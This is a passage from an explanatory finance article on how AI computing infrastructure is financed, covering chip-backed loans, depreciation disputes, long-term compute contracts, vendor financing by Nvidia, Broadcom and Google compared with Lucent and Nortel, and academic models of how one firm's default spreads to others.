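Meta pays for this treatment through higher rent. The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. On $27 billion, one point is $270 million a year, or more than $5 billion by 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it as a software company with few physical assets, and because more debt might harm its credit rating. Meta may also want the right to leave every four years, which is valuable if nobody knows what kind of data centre it will need in 2037. But the guarantee removes part of that flexibility, so it is hard to say how much of the extra interest pays for the right to leave and how much pays for keeping debt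 off Meta's balance sheet.

### Loans secured on chips

Hyperion's lenders have a claim on land, buildings and power connections, which should remain useful for decades. Lenders can also take chips as security, which they can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. CoreWeave helped to establish this kind of borrowing in August 2023, when it raised $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips at an interest rate 9.62 percentage points above the market benchmark. Two years later, it borrowed $2.6 billion at 4 points above the benchmark to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. Lenders may have learned that these loans were safer than they first thought, or they may have become less careful, as Minsky would have expected in good times.

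How well the chips protect a lender depends on what share of their price the lender lends (the *advance rate*), how quickly the borrower must repay the debt, and what a buyer would pay for the chips if the lender had to sell them.

Suppose a company buys chips for 100 and borrows 80 of that, an advance rate of 80%. Ignoring interest, it repays 16 a year for five years, while the resale value of the chips falls by 40% a year.

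| End of year | Debt remaining | Resale value | Lender's position if it has to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 20 to spare |
| 1 | 64 | 60 | 4 short |
| 2 | 48 | 36 | 12 short |
| 3 | 32 | 22 | 10 short |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 3 short |

The loan looks safest on the day the lender makes it. After two years the borrower has repaid 32, on schedule, but the chips have lost 64 in value. If the borrower defaults then, the lender loses a quarter of the 48 still owed.

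A lender can avoid this by demanding faster repayment. If the loan were repaid over three years instead of five, the debt would fall to 53 after one year and 27 after two, and the chips would be worth more than the debt throughout. But the company would have to repay about 27 a year instead of 16, which it can manage only if the chips earn a lot early. Lowering the advance rate to 60% would nearly solve the problem too, leaving a shortfall of at most about 2, but the company would need to put up 40 of its own money instead of 20.

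The shortfall matters only if the borrower stops paying. A company whose customers keep paying can repay the whole loan without selling any chips, so lenders to specialist compute providers examine the rental contracts closely. The greater danger is that customers stop paying and resale values collapse for the same reason. Hepp pointed out that if several large AI labs broke their commitments together, many used chips could reach the market at once and push prices down. If the chips in the example sold for 18 instead of 36 after two years, the lender would lose 30 of its 48.

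Lenders have long made similar loans against aircraft. An airliner flies for decades, and many airlines can use it. But Van Nieuwerburgh notes that AI hardware has a shorter economic life and that its value depends on how AI models develop.

Chip-backed lending is nevertheless growing quickly. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special purpose vehicle to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. That is as much as all the loans in Hepp's riskiest layer combined. The vehicle buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays the debt from the lease payments, so the debt stays off Anthropic's books. The senior lenders accepted a low interest rate because Broadcom, which makes the chips, had promised to cover any shortfall if the vehicle had to sell the chips.

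### How long a chip stays useful

No large market in used AI chips has been through a slump, so lenders have to guess at resale values. One guide is company accounts, in which most of the large buyers, such as Alphabet, spread the cost of their equipment over five or six years.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued that the chips had a useful life of only two to three years. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation (the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete) by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers based their four- to six-year depreciation schedules on how long they used the chips in practice.

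Technology companies disagree about how long their data centre equipment will stay useful. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, because AI technology was advancing faster. The same month, Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

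Evidence from chips in use mostly supports the longer lives. Google said in late 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully used. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that Nvidia chips launched in 2020 were fully booked too, and that when a contract for some newer H100 chips ended, the company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but their claims are plausible because an old chip costs little to run. An H100 with its share of the cooling and other equipment uses roughly 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip rented for around $2 an hour in 2025, so an owner with spare space and power would keep it running even if the rent fell by 90%.

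If a data centre has no spare space or power, its owner may replace an old chip that is still profitable. A newer chip does much more work with the same electricity, so the owner may earn more by switching.

Rental prices for AI chips are less reassuring than how much the chips are used. In June 2025, Amazon's cloud business cut its standard price for servers with H100 chips by 44%, less than two years after introducing them. Prices later rose. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and about $2.35 in March 2026, even though the chips were older and Nvidia was selling better ones. A fixed depreciation schedule cannot capture such swings, because rent depends on the scarcity of computing power as well as the chip's age.

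Part of the dispute comes from confusing how long chips stay useful with how quickly they lose resale value. Chips can stay in use for six years and still lose most of their resale value in the first two. A company that spreads a cost of 100 evenly over six years would value the chips at 67 after two years, but the lender in the earlier example could sell them for only 36. The company's schedule may be reasonable if the chips keep earning rent, but the lender cannot rely on it, because lenders mainly need to sell chips when customers have stopped paying. The high rents of 2026 are weak evidence of what chips would be worth then, because they come from a shortage that a bust would probably end.

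### What a long contract is worth

A signed contract makes every layer of this debt easier to raise, but some contracts can protect a lender much more than others of the same length. Suppose a customer agrees to pay 10 a year to rent capacity for ten years. If it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity (a *take-or-pay* contract), the provider can expect 100. If the customer can leave on 90 days' notice, the provider can count on only about 2.5. Hepp therefore advises investors to check termination rights, minimum volumes, guarantees, and whether the customer can renegotiate the price.

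If a hyperscaler that both owns and rents data centres needs less capacity when a lease ends, it can move the work into its own buildings and leave the rented one empty. Landlords may then lose a large share of their tenants' business even if total demand for computing falls only slightly.

A contract that the customer cannot cancel is still worth only what the customer can pay. Oracle, for example, reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of August 2025, up from $138 billion three months earlier. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, beginning in 2027. OpenAI thus accounted for most of the increase and about two-thirds of the total.

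OpenAI's contract with Oracle would cost it an average of $60 billion a year, more than its revenue in late 2026. OpenAI can pay if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money. Otherwise Oracle would have to accept less, wait longer or find other customers.

Oracle has to commit to leases before it receives most of this revenue. In December 2025, it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. They run for 15 to 19 years. If the payments were spread evenly over 16 years, Oracle would still owe about $170 billion after five years, when a five-year customer contract would have ended. Not all of these leases are for OpenAI, but because they last much longer than such a contract, Oracle depends heavily on customers renewing.

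The developers' lenders may have been reassured by having Oracle as a tenant. AI labs such as OpenAI have no public credit rating, so they get expensive data centres through companies that have one, which Van Nieuwerburgh compares to renting a hyperscaler's balance sheet. This works well when the rated company has plenty of other income. Oracle's spending already far exceeds its operating cash flow, so it has less to fall back on than Microsoft or Alphabet. A lender who treats Oracle's promise to pay as independent of OpenAI's may therefore be exposed to the same risk twice.

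Contracts can also help a provider borrow before its customers have paid. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), calls these contracts "quasi-credit". A large order raises the provider's market value, which helps it borrow to build more. Oracle's shares rose 36% in a day when it announced its customers' orders in September 2025, and it sold $18 billion of bonds two weeks later.

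When a company's share price falls, raising money by selling shares becomes more expensive. By February 2026, Oracle's shares had lost more than half of their peak value as investors worried about its debt and its dependence on OpenAI. That month, the company said it would raise $45–50 billion during the year, about half of it by selling shares and similar securities. Oracle had to give up a larger part of the business for each dollar it raised this way than it would have in September 2025, although its contract with OpenAI was still in place.

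Oracle's executives have argued that the risk is smaller than it looks, because they could switch capacity from one customer to another within hours. That would protect Oracle well if OpenAI left while computing power was scarce, but much less if it left because demand for AI had fallen. Other customers would then want less capacity too, and Oracle would still owe the rent.

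## Suppliers that finance their own customers

In *vendor financing*, a supplier lends to, invests in or provides guarantees for its own customers. People call it circular financing when the money comes back to the supplier as orders. Broadcom covers losses on Anthropic's chip debt, and Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Both companies sell more chips when their customers can borrow. Carmakers have lent to car buyers for a century without much harm, but the practice makes a supplier's sales a poorer guide to demand, and the supplier can lose money on the financing just as customers stop ordering.

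### One sale, followed through the accounts

Suppose a supplier invests 10 in a customer, which spends the 10 on chips that cost the supplier 3 to make. The supplier reports revenue of 10 and gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making the product) of 7. It has recovered the 10 it invested but spent 3 making the chips, so it has 3 less in cash and a stake in the customer. If the customer rents out the chips at a profit, the stake may be worth 10 or much more. If the customer fails, the supplier writes off the 10. It then has a total loss of 3, reported as a profit of 7 first and a loss of 10 later.

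The effect on the supplier's share price can be far larger, because investors often value a company at a multiple of its yearly earnings. If the supplier earns 70 a year without the deal and its shares trade at 30 times earnings, the company is worth 2,100. The extra 7 in earnings (ignoring tax) raises that to 2,310, so the supplier has added 210 to its market value by spending 3 in cash.

The supplier's market value rises only if investors expect the extra 7 in earnings to recur. For that to happen, the customer must find money elsewhere or the supplier must invest another 10 next year. When the orders stop, the added 210 in market value disappears. If investors also lose confidence and pay only 25 times earnings, the company is worth 1,750, or 560 less than at its peak. Multiples in the telecom boom were higher than in this example. Knowledge at Wharton put Lucent's at about 48, and Cisco's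 at more than 88 even after its shares had halved.

The supplier could instead lend the 10 or guarantee a loan from someone else. If the customer fails and the chips are worthless, the supplier loses 3 in every case, but the timing differs. With a guarantee, an outside lender provides the money, so the supplier first gains 7 in cash and later owes up to 10.

Chips cost much less to make than they sell for, which helps explain why suppliers finance customers whom banks turn away. A bank that lends 10 needs to be nearly certain of repayment. A supplier that lends 10 worth of chips has spent only 3 on them, so it breaks even with a 30% chance of full repayment. This reasoning fails when chips are scarce, because the supplier could have sold the same chips to someone else for 10 in cash. Nvidia's chips were scarce in 2026, so it probably had other reasons to finance buyers. For example, it may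 want more customers that, unlike Google and Amazon, do not design competing chips.

### Lucent and Nortel

Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had promised Wall Street double-digit growth. When Martina Hund-Mejean took over its treasury, she found that the sales staff had ignored warnings about customers' credit. Salespeople offered as much Lucent-backed financing as it took to close a deal, even an unprofitable one (Treasury & Risk, 2002).

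Carriers most wanted loans from their equipment suppliers when other lenders had become cautious. Euromoney's *Equipment suppliers dial in to customer risk* described mobile operators turning to their suppliers after banks and bond investors had reduced their lending. A supplier that lends at that point attracts many of the borrowers whom others have just refused.

Lucent committed $5.7 billion in credit to customers in 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of that year and cut them to $2.8 billion within three months. Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to a carrier called NETtel, and after NETtel went bankrupt, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million.

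Winstar was Lucent's largest problem borrower. Tech Monitor reported that Lucent gave the carrier several extensions on a missed payment before it stopped lending. In 2005, a bankruptcy judge found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report the revenue.

When the carrier Jato failed, it handed its equipment to Lucent, its biggest creditor. Lucent's policy was to refurbish and resell such equipment. An analyst interviewed for eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* expected Lucent to take a loss on the resale and the used equipment to compete with its new products. A chip maker that had to sell a failed customer's chips would face the same problem.

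Lucent set aside about $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 financial year. In the last quarter of that year, its sales fell 28% to $5.2 billion and it lost $8.8 billion, mostly from restructuring, according to the Indian technology site CIOL. Nortel's sales fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to $17.5 billion in 2001. Its shares fell by a third in one day in February 2001, when it warned that the American slowdown would last most of the year.

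The loans made Lucent's troubles worse but probably did not cause most of them. Its quarterly sales fell by the equivalent of about $8 billion a year, more than all the credit it had promised. Lucent had made some of the lost sales only by financing them, but carriers that had never borrowed from it stopped buying too.

### Nvidia's support for its customers

In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, as part of a plan for OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later, it announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia accounted for $30 billion of OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. In late July, it valued all its stakes in private companies at $47.9 billion, so it cannot have put even half of the $100 billion into OpenAI by then. It had also promised a further $25 billion, subject to conditions, to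 AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

Nvidia can also record a gain on these stakes when a private customer raises money at a higher valuation. Its gains on shares came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July, about a sixth of its pre-tax income, though some were on companies that are not customers. A fall in AI valuations would therefore reduce its reported profit even if it sold as many chips as before.

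Nvidia has agreed to rent computing capacity from specialist providers that buy its systems. Its agreement with CoreWeave covers $6.3 billion of capacity and runs until early 2032. By July 2026, Nvidia's commitments under such agreements came to $36 billion. The provider can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, so Nvidia will pay for it mainly when nobody else wants it at a good price. This protects the provider's lenders when demand is weak, but it exposes Nvidia to a risk that grows as demand for its own chips falls.

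Nvidia made a much larger promise for a planned OpenAI campus in Ohio. Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that Nvidia first considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion. The guarantees it signed in August 2026 are capped at $105 billion. They cover part of OpenAI's rent and electricity payments on about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and take effect in stages as the buildings open, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. Nvidia's obligation shrinks over each 20-year lease and ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

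In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Filling it would take about $120 billion of chips and other hardware, based on the equipment cost per megawatt in Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200-megawatt campus, and the owner would have to replace much of the equipment during a 20-year lease. Nvidia could therefore earn a large profit from the site even if it later had to pay some of the rent. Including smaller guarantees, Nvidia's maximum exposure was $118 billion in October, and it had paid nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

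In August 2026, Nvidia also announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. InvestmentNews' *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described chips as long-lived assets that investors could own, as they do toll roads. The plan would reduce the need for Nvidia to support its customers if outside investors accept the losses on these loans, but most of the risk would stay with Nvidia if they lend only against its guarantees.

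### Google, Broadcom and Anthropic

Google supplies Anthropic with chips it designs, owns part of the company, and backs the rent on several of its data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified five sites where developers have borrowed $15.2 billion to build for Fluidstack, a specialist compute provider that serves Anthropic. Google bears part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a final payment towards the debt. In exchange, it received the right to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer.

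In November 2026, Google agreed to support Anthropic's own leases on another TeraWulf site, in Kentucky. The 20-year leases should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unusual condition in the agreement. For six years, Google cannot withdraw its support for a lease as long as its chips can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. This gives the developer and its lenders a reason to want Anthropic to keep using Google's chips.

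Broadcom's guarantee covers the chips instead of the buildings. The Apollo and Blackstone vehicle leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic for five years, and its lenders have different levels of protection:

| Debt | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom cover a shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, class A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Senior, class A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
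| Junior, class B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Its payments to the senior lenders are reportedly limited to $29 billion.

The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Part of that gap exists because the A2 lenders are repaid first, so Epoch AI treats the full gap as an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI also took the $4.5 billion of junior debt as evidence that investors will lend on Anthropic's promise and the chips alone. Carriers that could borrow only from their suppliers were in a different position, but the junior debt is just 13% of the total.

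The arrangement could become much larger. Apollo (2026) announced that the partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI labs, including OpenAI, through 2028. The $35 billion deal pays for a little over one gigawatt. If the partners financed 20 gigawatts at a similar cost per gigawatt and Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, Broadcom would be backing roughly $600 billion of debt.

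### Guarantees that fail together with the borrower

A guarantee helps a lender only if the guarantor can pay when the borrower cannot. The lender's risk is therefore

chance of a loss = chance that the borrower fails × chance that the guarantor cannot pay, given that the borrower has failed

If the borrower and the guarantor each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% when their failures are independent, but 5% when the guarantor fails in half of the cases in which the borrower does. The lender is then five times as likely to lose money, even though the guarantor's own chance of failing is the same.

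How much the guarantor owes also depends on why the borrower failed. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed its senior lenders 20. If Anthropic had lost customers to a rival, other AI companies would want the chips, which might sell for 15. Broadcom would then owe 5, and its own sales would hold up. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, the chips might sell for only 6. Broadcom would owe 14 after losing many of its own orders, and other lenders might be calling on its guarantees at the same time.

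Hepp's article for Chicago Booth compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed mortgage securities before 2008. Those insurers could have handled scattered defaults, but a national fall in house prices produced claims on many of their guarantees at once. The comparison somewhat overstates Broadcom's risk, because Broadcom also earns money from business software and its obligation shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. Google's guarantees are safer still, because Google could pay them out of advertising revenue. Nvidia has the least income from elsewhere, with 93% of its revenue coming from data centres.

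### How far the comparison with Lucent holds

Nvidia's finances are much stronger than Lucent's were. Lucent used $2.2 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2000, and by February it was in tense talks with its bankers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nortel, Corning Plunge on Outlook*. It eventually arranged $6.5 billion of credit, Computerworld reported. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. In July it held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities, well above its debt of $33.4 billion.

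However, Nvidia has promised more relative to its sales than Lucent did. Its maximum guarantees, agreements to rent unsold capacity and promised investments total about $180 billion, or 39% of a year's sales at the latest pace. Lucent's $5.7 billion was about 20% of its yearly sales before they fell. Most of Nvidia's total is for rent on buildings that do not exist yet. A year's profit at the current rate would more than cover the full $180 billion, but Nvidia's profit could be lower by the time its customers defaulted.

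Nvidia has also promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity from its own suppliers, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, but in a sharp downturn the rest could cost it more than all its support for customers.

Much of Nvidia's support has been equity, which is safer for the customer than Lucent's loans were. A carrier that missed a payment to Lucent could end up in bankruptcy, but a company does not owe Nvidia fixed payments on its shares. Nvidia also cannot lose more than it invested. These advantages do not extend to guarantees or agreements to rent unsold capacity, which require Nvidia to pay cash in bad times.

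Nvidia also appears to have large demand from customers it does not finance. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, and they pay for most of their equipment out of their own income. The other $47.5 billion came from specialist compute providers, industrial companies and other businesses.

In the six months to July, Nvidia added a net $31 billion to its stakes in private companies, equal to 17% of its total revenue but 43% of its data-centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers. As an estimate of the share of those sales that Nvidia helped finance, 43% could be far too high, because some of the money went to companies that buy few chips. It could also be too low, because a customer that borrows $4 for every $1 Nvidia invests can buy $5 worth of chips.

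In August, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) also raised the concern that Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers had grown 13% in a quarter while its other data-centre sales had grown 25%, and that customers were taking 60 days to pay, up from 45. The next quarter was more reassuring, as sales grew about 23% to hyperscalers and 18% to other data-centre customers. Unlike Lucent, which offered generous terms to customers with poor credit ratings, Nvidia says it gives its longest payment terms, of 90 days to a year, to customers with good ratings.

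### Separating outside demand from financed demand

Suppose a supplier's sales rise from 80 to 100 in a year, while the part that customers pay for with the supplier's money or guarantees rises from 5 to 30. Total sales have grown by 25%, but sales without the supplier's financial support have fallen from 75 to 70. An investor who sees only the totals would think demand was booming.

eWeek found that suppliers recorded financed sales in so many ways during the telecom boom that outsiders struggled to compare them. Nvidia now publishes the total of its commitments and guarantees, a considerable improvement. But its breakdown of revenue by customer type does not show who funded the purchases. Chips that Oracle buys to serve OpenAI count as sales to a hyperscaler, even if OpenAI pays Oracle with money that Nvidia invested.

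Four disclosures would make the difference much clearer:

- how much revenue comes from customers in which the supplier owns shares, or whose debts or leases it supports
- how much capacity the supplier rents back from its customers, and how much of that it actually uses
- what would trigger each large guarantee, and the most the supplier could owe if several borrowers defaulted together
- how much of their computing bills the AI labs pay from customers' money, and how much from investors' money

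Suppliers could provide the first three from their own records. Only the labs can provide the last, which matters most for judging whether demand would survive if investors stopped funding the labs. Anthropic has begun to disclose such figures in the filing for its share listing, while OpenAI was still private in December 2026.

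## How one firm's failure spreads to others

A firm that cannot pay its debts passes part of its loss to its creditors. Selling its assets lowers the price of similar assets that other firms own, and lenders who have just lost money may stop lending to sound borrowers too. Several firms can also fail at about the same time because they relied on the same customers, even if none owed the others anything. Unpaid debts are the most visible of these four channels but usually do the least damage on their own.

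### Unpaid debts

Suppose firm A owes firm B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes 100 to outsiders such as pension funds. B has other assets worth 10, and C has other assets worth 30. As long as A pays in full, B has 110 to cover its debt of 90, and C has 120 to cover its debt of 100. Then A's assets fall in value from 100 to 60.

What each firm can pay now depends on what the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out all the payments together from one rule:

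payment = the smaller of (what the firm owes) and (its own assets + what other firms pay it)

A firm in default divides its assets among its creditors in proportion to their claims, and its shareholders get nothing. The calculation of payments starts by assuming that every firm pays in full, then lowers the payments of those that cannot, and repeats until nothing changes. The table shows the results, first when default destroys no assets and then when each default destroys 20% of the defaulter's assets.

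| Firm | Owes | Pays if default costs nothing | Pays if default destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 48 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 46.4 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 61.1 |

If default costs nothing, B defaults but C just survives. B's shareholders lose 20, C's shareholders lose 20, and the outsiders get all their money. The losses still total 40, the amount by which A's assets fell, because the debts only determine who bears the loss.

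In practice, defaults add to losses because lawyers charge fees, customers leave, and creditors wait months for their money. In the last column, B has only 58 (10 of its own and 48 from A), and its default reduces that to 46.4. C then has 76.4 and also fails. The total loss rises to about 79, almost half of it caused by the defaults themselves.

*A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) explains that Eisenberg and Noe's original model assumes default has no costs, and that adding them can allow more than one set of payments to satisfy the model. Suppose two firms owe each other 100, and each also owes outsiders 10 and has 15 of its own. If both pay in full, each has 115 to cover debts of 110. But if each pays the other only 40, each has 55, loses 11 to default costs, and divides the remaining 44 among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them, so the other firm again gets 40. The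 firms own the same assets in both cases, so a loss of confidence alone could make both default.

### Why chains of unpaid debt rarely run far

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, compared a financial system with an otherwise identical one in which the firms owed each other nothing. The links typically added only modestly to expected losses. To show why, they calculated the most that one firm's failure can cost the other firms in the network:

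contagion index = β × (c − w)

Here c is the value of the firm's assets apart from its claims on other firms in the network, w is its net worth (assets minus debts), and β is the share of its debts owed to those firms. Its shareholders absorb losses up to w, and only a share β of any further loss falls on other firms in the network. If a group of those firms has a combined net worth above the index, this firm's unpaid debts alone cannot make the whole group fail.

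In one of their examples, the bank at the center of the network has 150 in outside assets. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four smaller banks, which each have a net worth of 5. Its net worth is 10 and its index is 2/7 × 140, or 40. Because that exceeds the smaller banks' combined net worth of 20, its losses could make all four fail, but only if it lost more than 80. Its shareholders would bear the first 10 of that 80, outsiders 50, and the smaller banks 20.

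Such a large loss is much less likely than several smaller ones. Suppose each bank has a one in ten chance of losing more than 10, and that chance falls tenfold with each further 10. The middle bank then has a one in 100 million chance of losing more than 80, while the chance that all five banks fail from their own losses is one in a thousand. If extreme losses are more common than this pattern implies, contagion becomes relatively more likely. But banks also tend to lose money at the same time, which makes separate failures more likely.

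For the 50 largest European banks in 2011 stress tests, the index averaged 3.2 times a bank's own net worth, so a typical bank could not bring down a group with a combined net worth above that level through unpaid debts alone. Failure spread so easily from A to C because A had no net worth and owed all its debt to B.

Glasserman and Young also found that default costs must be quite large to add much to expected losses. In the example, any extra cost would have ruined C because it had nothing left to spare, but most losses are too small to leave a whole chain of firms in that position.

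A study of actual failures, Helwege and Zhang's *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, likewise found that financial firms' exposures to troubled rivals were small and did not typically cause a cascade.

### When many links help and when they harm

When firms lend to many others, one firm's loss spreads widely, which helps only if the others can absorb it. For example, five banks might owe each other large, equal sums, and each have 10 to spare after paying its depositors. If one loses 35, it is 25 short. If it owes the other four equally, each loses about 6 and survives.

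If the banks instead form a ring, with each owing money only to the next, the first bank's neighbor bears the whole loss of 25. It fails and is 15 short. The bank after it loses 15, fails, and is 5 short. The following bank loses 5 and survives. In total, three banks fail instead of one.

A loss of 60 reverses the advantage, because the five banks together can absorb only 50. If they all owe each other money, all five fail. If two of them deal only with each other, a loss of 60 at one makes both fail but doesn't affect the other three. Depositors and other outside creditors then lose 40, instead of the 10 they would lose if all five banks were linked.

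In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved, for networks of any size, that a network in which every bank lends to every other is the safest when one bank's loss is smaller than the whole system's spare resources. When the loss is larger, that network is one of the most fragile. They also showed that increasing all the debts between banks in the same proportion makes the system more fragile.

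Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They called financial systems "robust-yet-fragile" because contagion is rare but can spread very widely when it happens. They warned that how a system handled past shocks is not a reliable guide to how it will handle the next one. The Bank of England found limited spillovers from the market swings of 2026. That finding is therefore reassuring about shocks of that size, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a much larger one.

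### When the creditor is also a supplier

Companies that sell to each other are often more exposed than banks. A supplier that lets a customer pay later has made it a loan, usually without security. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the money it is waiting for and the customer's future business:

supplier's loss = debt × (1 − share recovered) + lost future profit

*Credit Contagion from Counterparty Risk* (Jorion and Zhang, 2008) measured these losses using American bankruptcy filings, which name a firm's 20 largest unsecured creditors. The study started with 721 bankruptcies between 1999 and 2005 and excluded creditors that had no traded shares or had other important news at the time. This left 251 bankruptcies and 694 cases of a creditor exposed to one of them. The study compared each creditor's share performance with that of other firms in its industry, to separate the effect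 of the bankruptcy from that of a general downturn.

Creditors' shares fell by an average of 1.9% relative to their industry over the 11 days around a debtor's bankruptcy filing. The fall was 2.3% for industrial companies but 0.3% for financial firms, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The average industrial creditor was owed about 0.3% of its market value, so the unpaid debt alone cannot explain the 2.3% fall.

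When the American retailer Kmart went bankrupt in January 2002, it owed $64 million to Handleman, a music distributor. Handleman's market value fell by nearly $100 million in about a month, well over the full amount of the debt. Lost business probably explains much of the difference, because Kmart was also Handleman's second-largest customer.

Jorion and Zhang (2010), in a presentation also titled *Credit Contagion from Counterparty Risk*, reported that rating agencies downgraded 23.6% of the industrial creditors over the following year, against 8.3% of comparable firms. Stock exchanges delisted few of the creditors in that year, but the share was still higher than for comparable firms (1.9% against 0.3%).

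The presentation also covers six cases in which the bankrupt firm had been one of the creditor's major customers. These creditors' shares fell by 23% in 11 days and 53% in 70 days. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but these shares fell far more than those of ordinary creditors.

Jacobson and von Schedvin (2015), in *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure*, used much more comprehensive records of suppliers' claims on failed customers. They found that the more a supplier lost, the more likely it was to go bankrupt, and concluded that both the unpaid debts and the fall in demand contributed.

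Lost business could hurt a compute provider far more than unpaid bills. A customer that pays monthly and fails in the second year of a five-year contract may owe only a month or two of rent, but the provider loses more than three years of expected income and may have borrowed against all of it.

### Falling collateral prices

A *fire sale* is a forced sale that lowers the price of similar assets held by others. It can harm borrowers who have no dealings with the seller, because it reduces the value of their *collateral*, the assets that secure their loans.

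Suppose a company has chips worth 100 and a debt of 75, and its loan contract limits the debt to 80% of the chips' value. If the price of chips falls by 10%, the chips are worth 90 and the limit drops to 72. The company is only 3 over the limit, but it has to sell chips worth 15 and use the money to repay debt, because each sale also lowers the limit. It then has chips worth 75 and a debt of 60.

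If other companies also sell chips, their combined sales may lower the price by another 5%. The company's remaining chips are then worth 71.25 and its borrowing limit is 57, so it is again 3 over the limit and has to sell another 15 worth of chips. It has now sold about a third of its chips, although it has never missed a payment. The loop ends when someone with spare cash decides chips are cheap enough to buy.

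When a failing firm sells its assets, the firms best able to use them are often in the same trouble, so suitable buyers are hard to find. Benmelech and Bergman studied this problem among American airlines in *Bankruptcy and the Collateral Channel* (2011). Airlines tend to buy the models they already fly because they have the pilots and spare parts. A bankrupt airline may therefore put aircraft up for sale and also stop being a likely buyer of the same models.

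Benmelech and Bergman examined 18,327 trades between 1994 and 2007 in bonds that 12 airlines had secured with specific aircraft. The bonds of solvent airlines yielded 2.08 percentage points more than government bonds when no likely buyer of the aircraft was bankrupt, and 3.39 points more when at least one was.

Much of that gap reflects bad years for the whole industry, when more airlines were bankrupt and all airline debt was riskier. Benmelech and Bergman therefore compared bonds backed by the same aircraft models as a bankrupt airline's fleet with bonds backed by other models. After they allowed for the year, the state of the industry and the particular bond, a first bankrupt buyer still added roughly half a percentage point to borrowing costs, with the largest increase for junior bonds. These figures reflect what investors expected the aircraft to sell for, not actual sale prices.

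The effect lasted only as long as the airline bankruptcies, but those took an average of 704 days. A patient aircraft owner can usually wait that long for prices to recover. A chip whose resale value falls by 40% a year would lose more than 60% of its value in that time, even without a fire sale.

Chips also resemble aircraft in that many owners have the same few models, and the companies that know how to run thousands of them could get into trouble together. In related work, Benmelech and Bergman found that airlines could borrow more, and at lower interest rates, against aircraft that more airlines could use. Many kinds of company can use AI chips, which should make them better collateral, but a buyer also needs suitable buildings and power. American law gives lenders special rights to recover aircraft from a bankrupt airline, but those rights do not cover chips.

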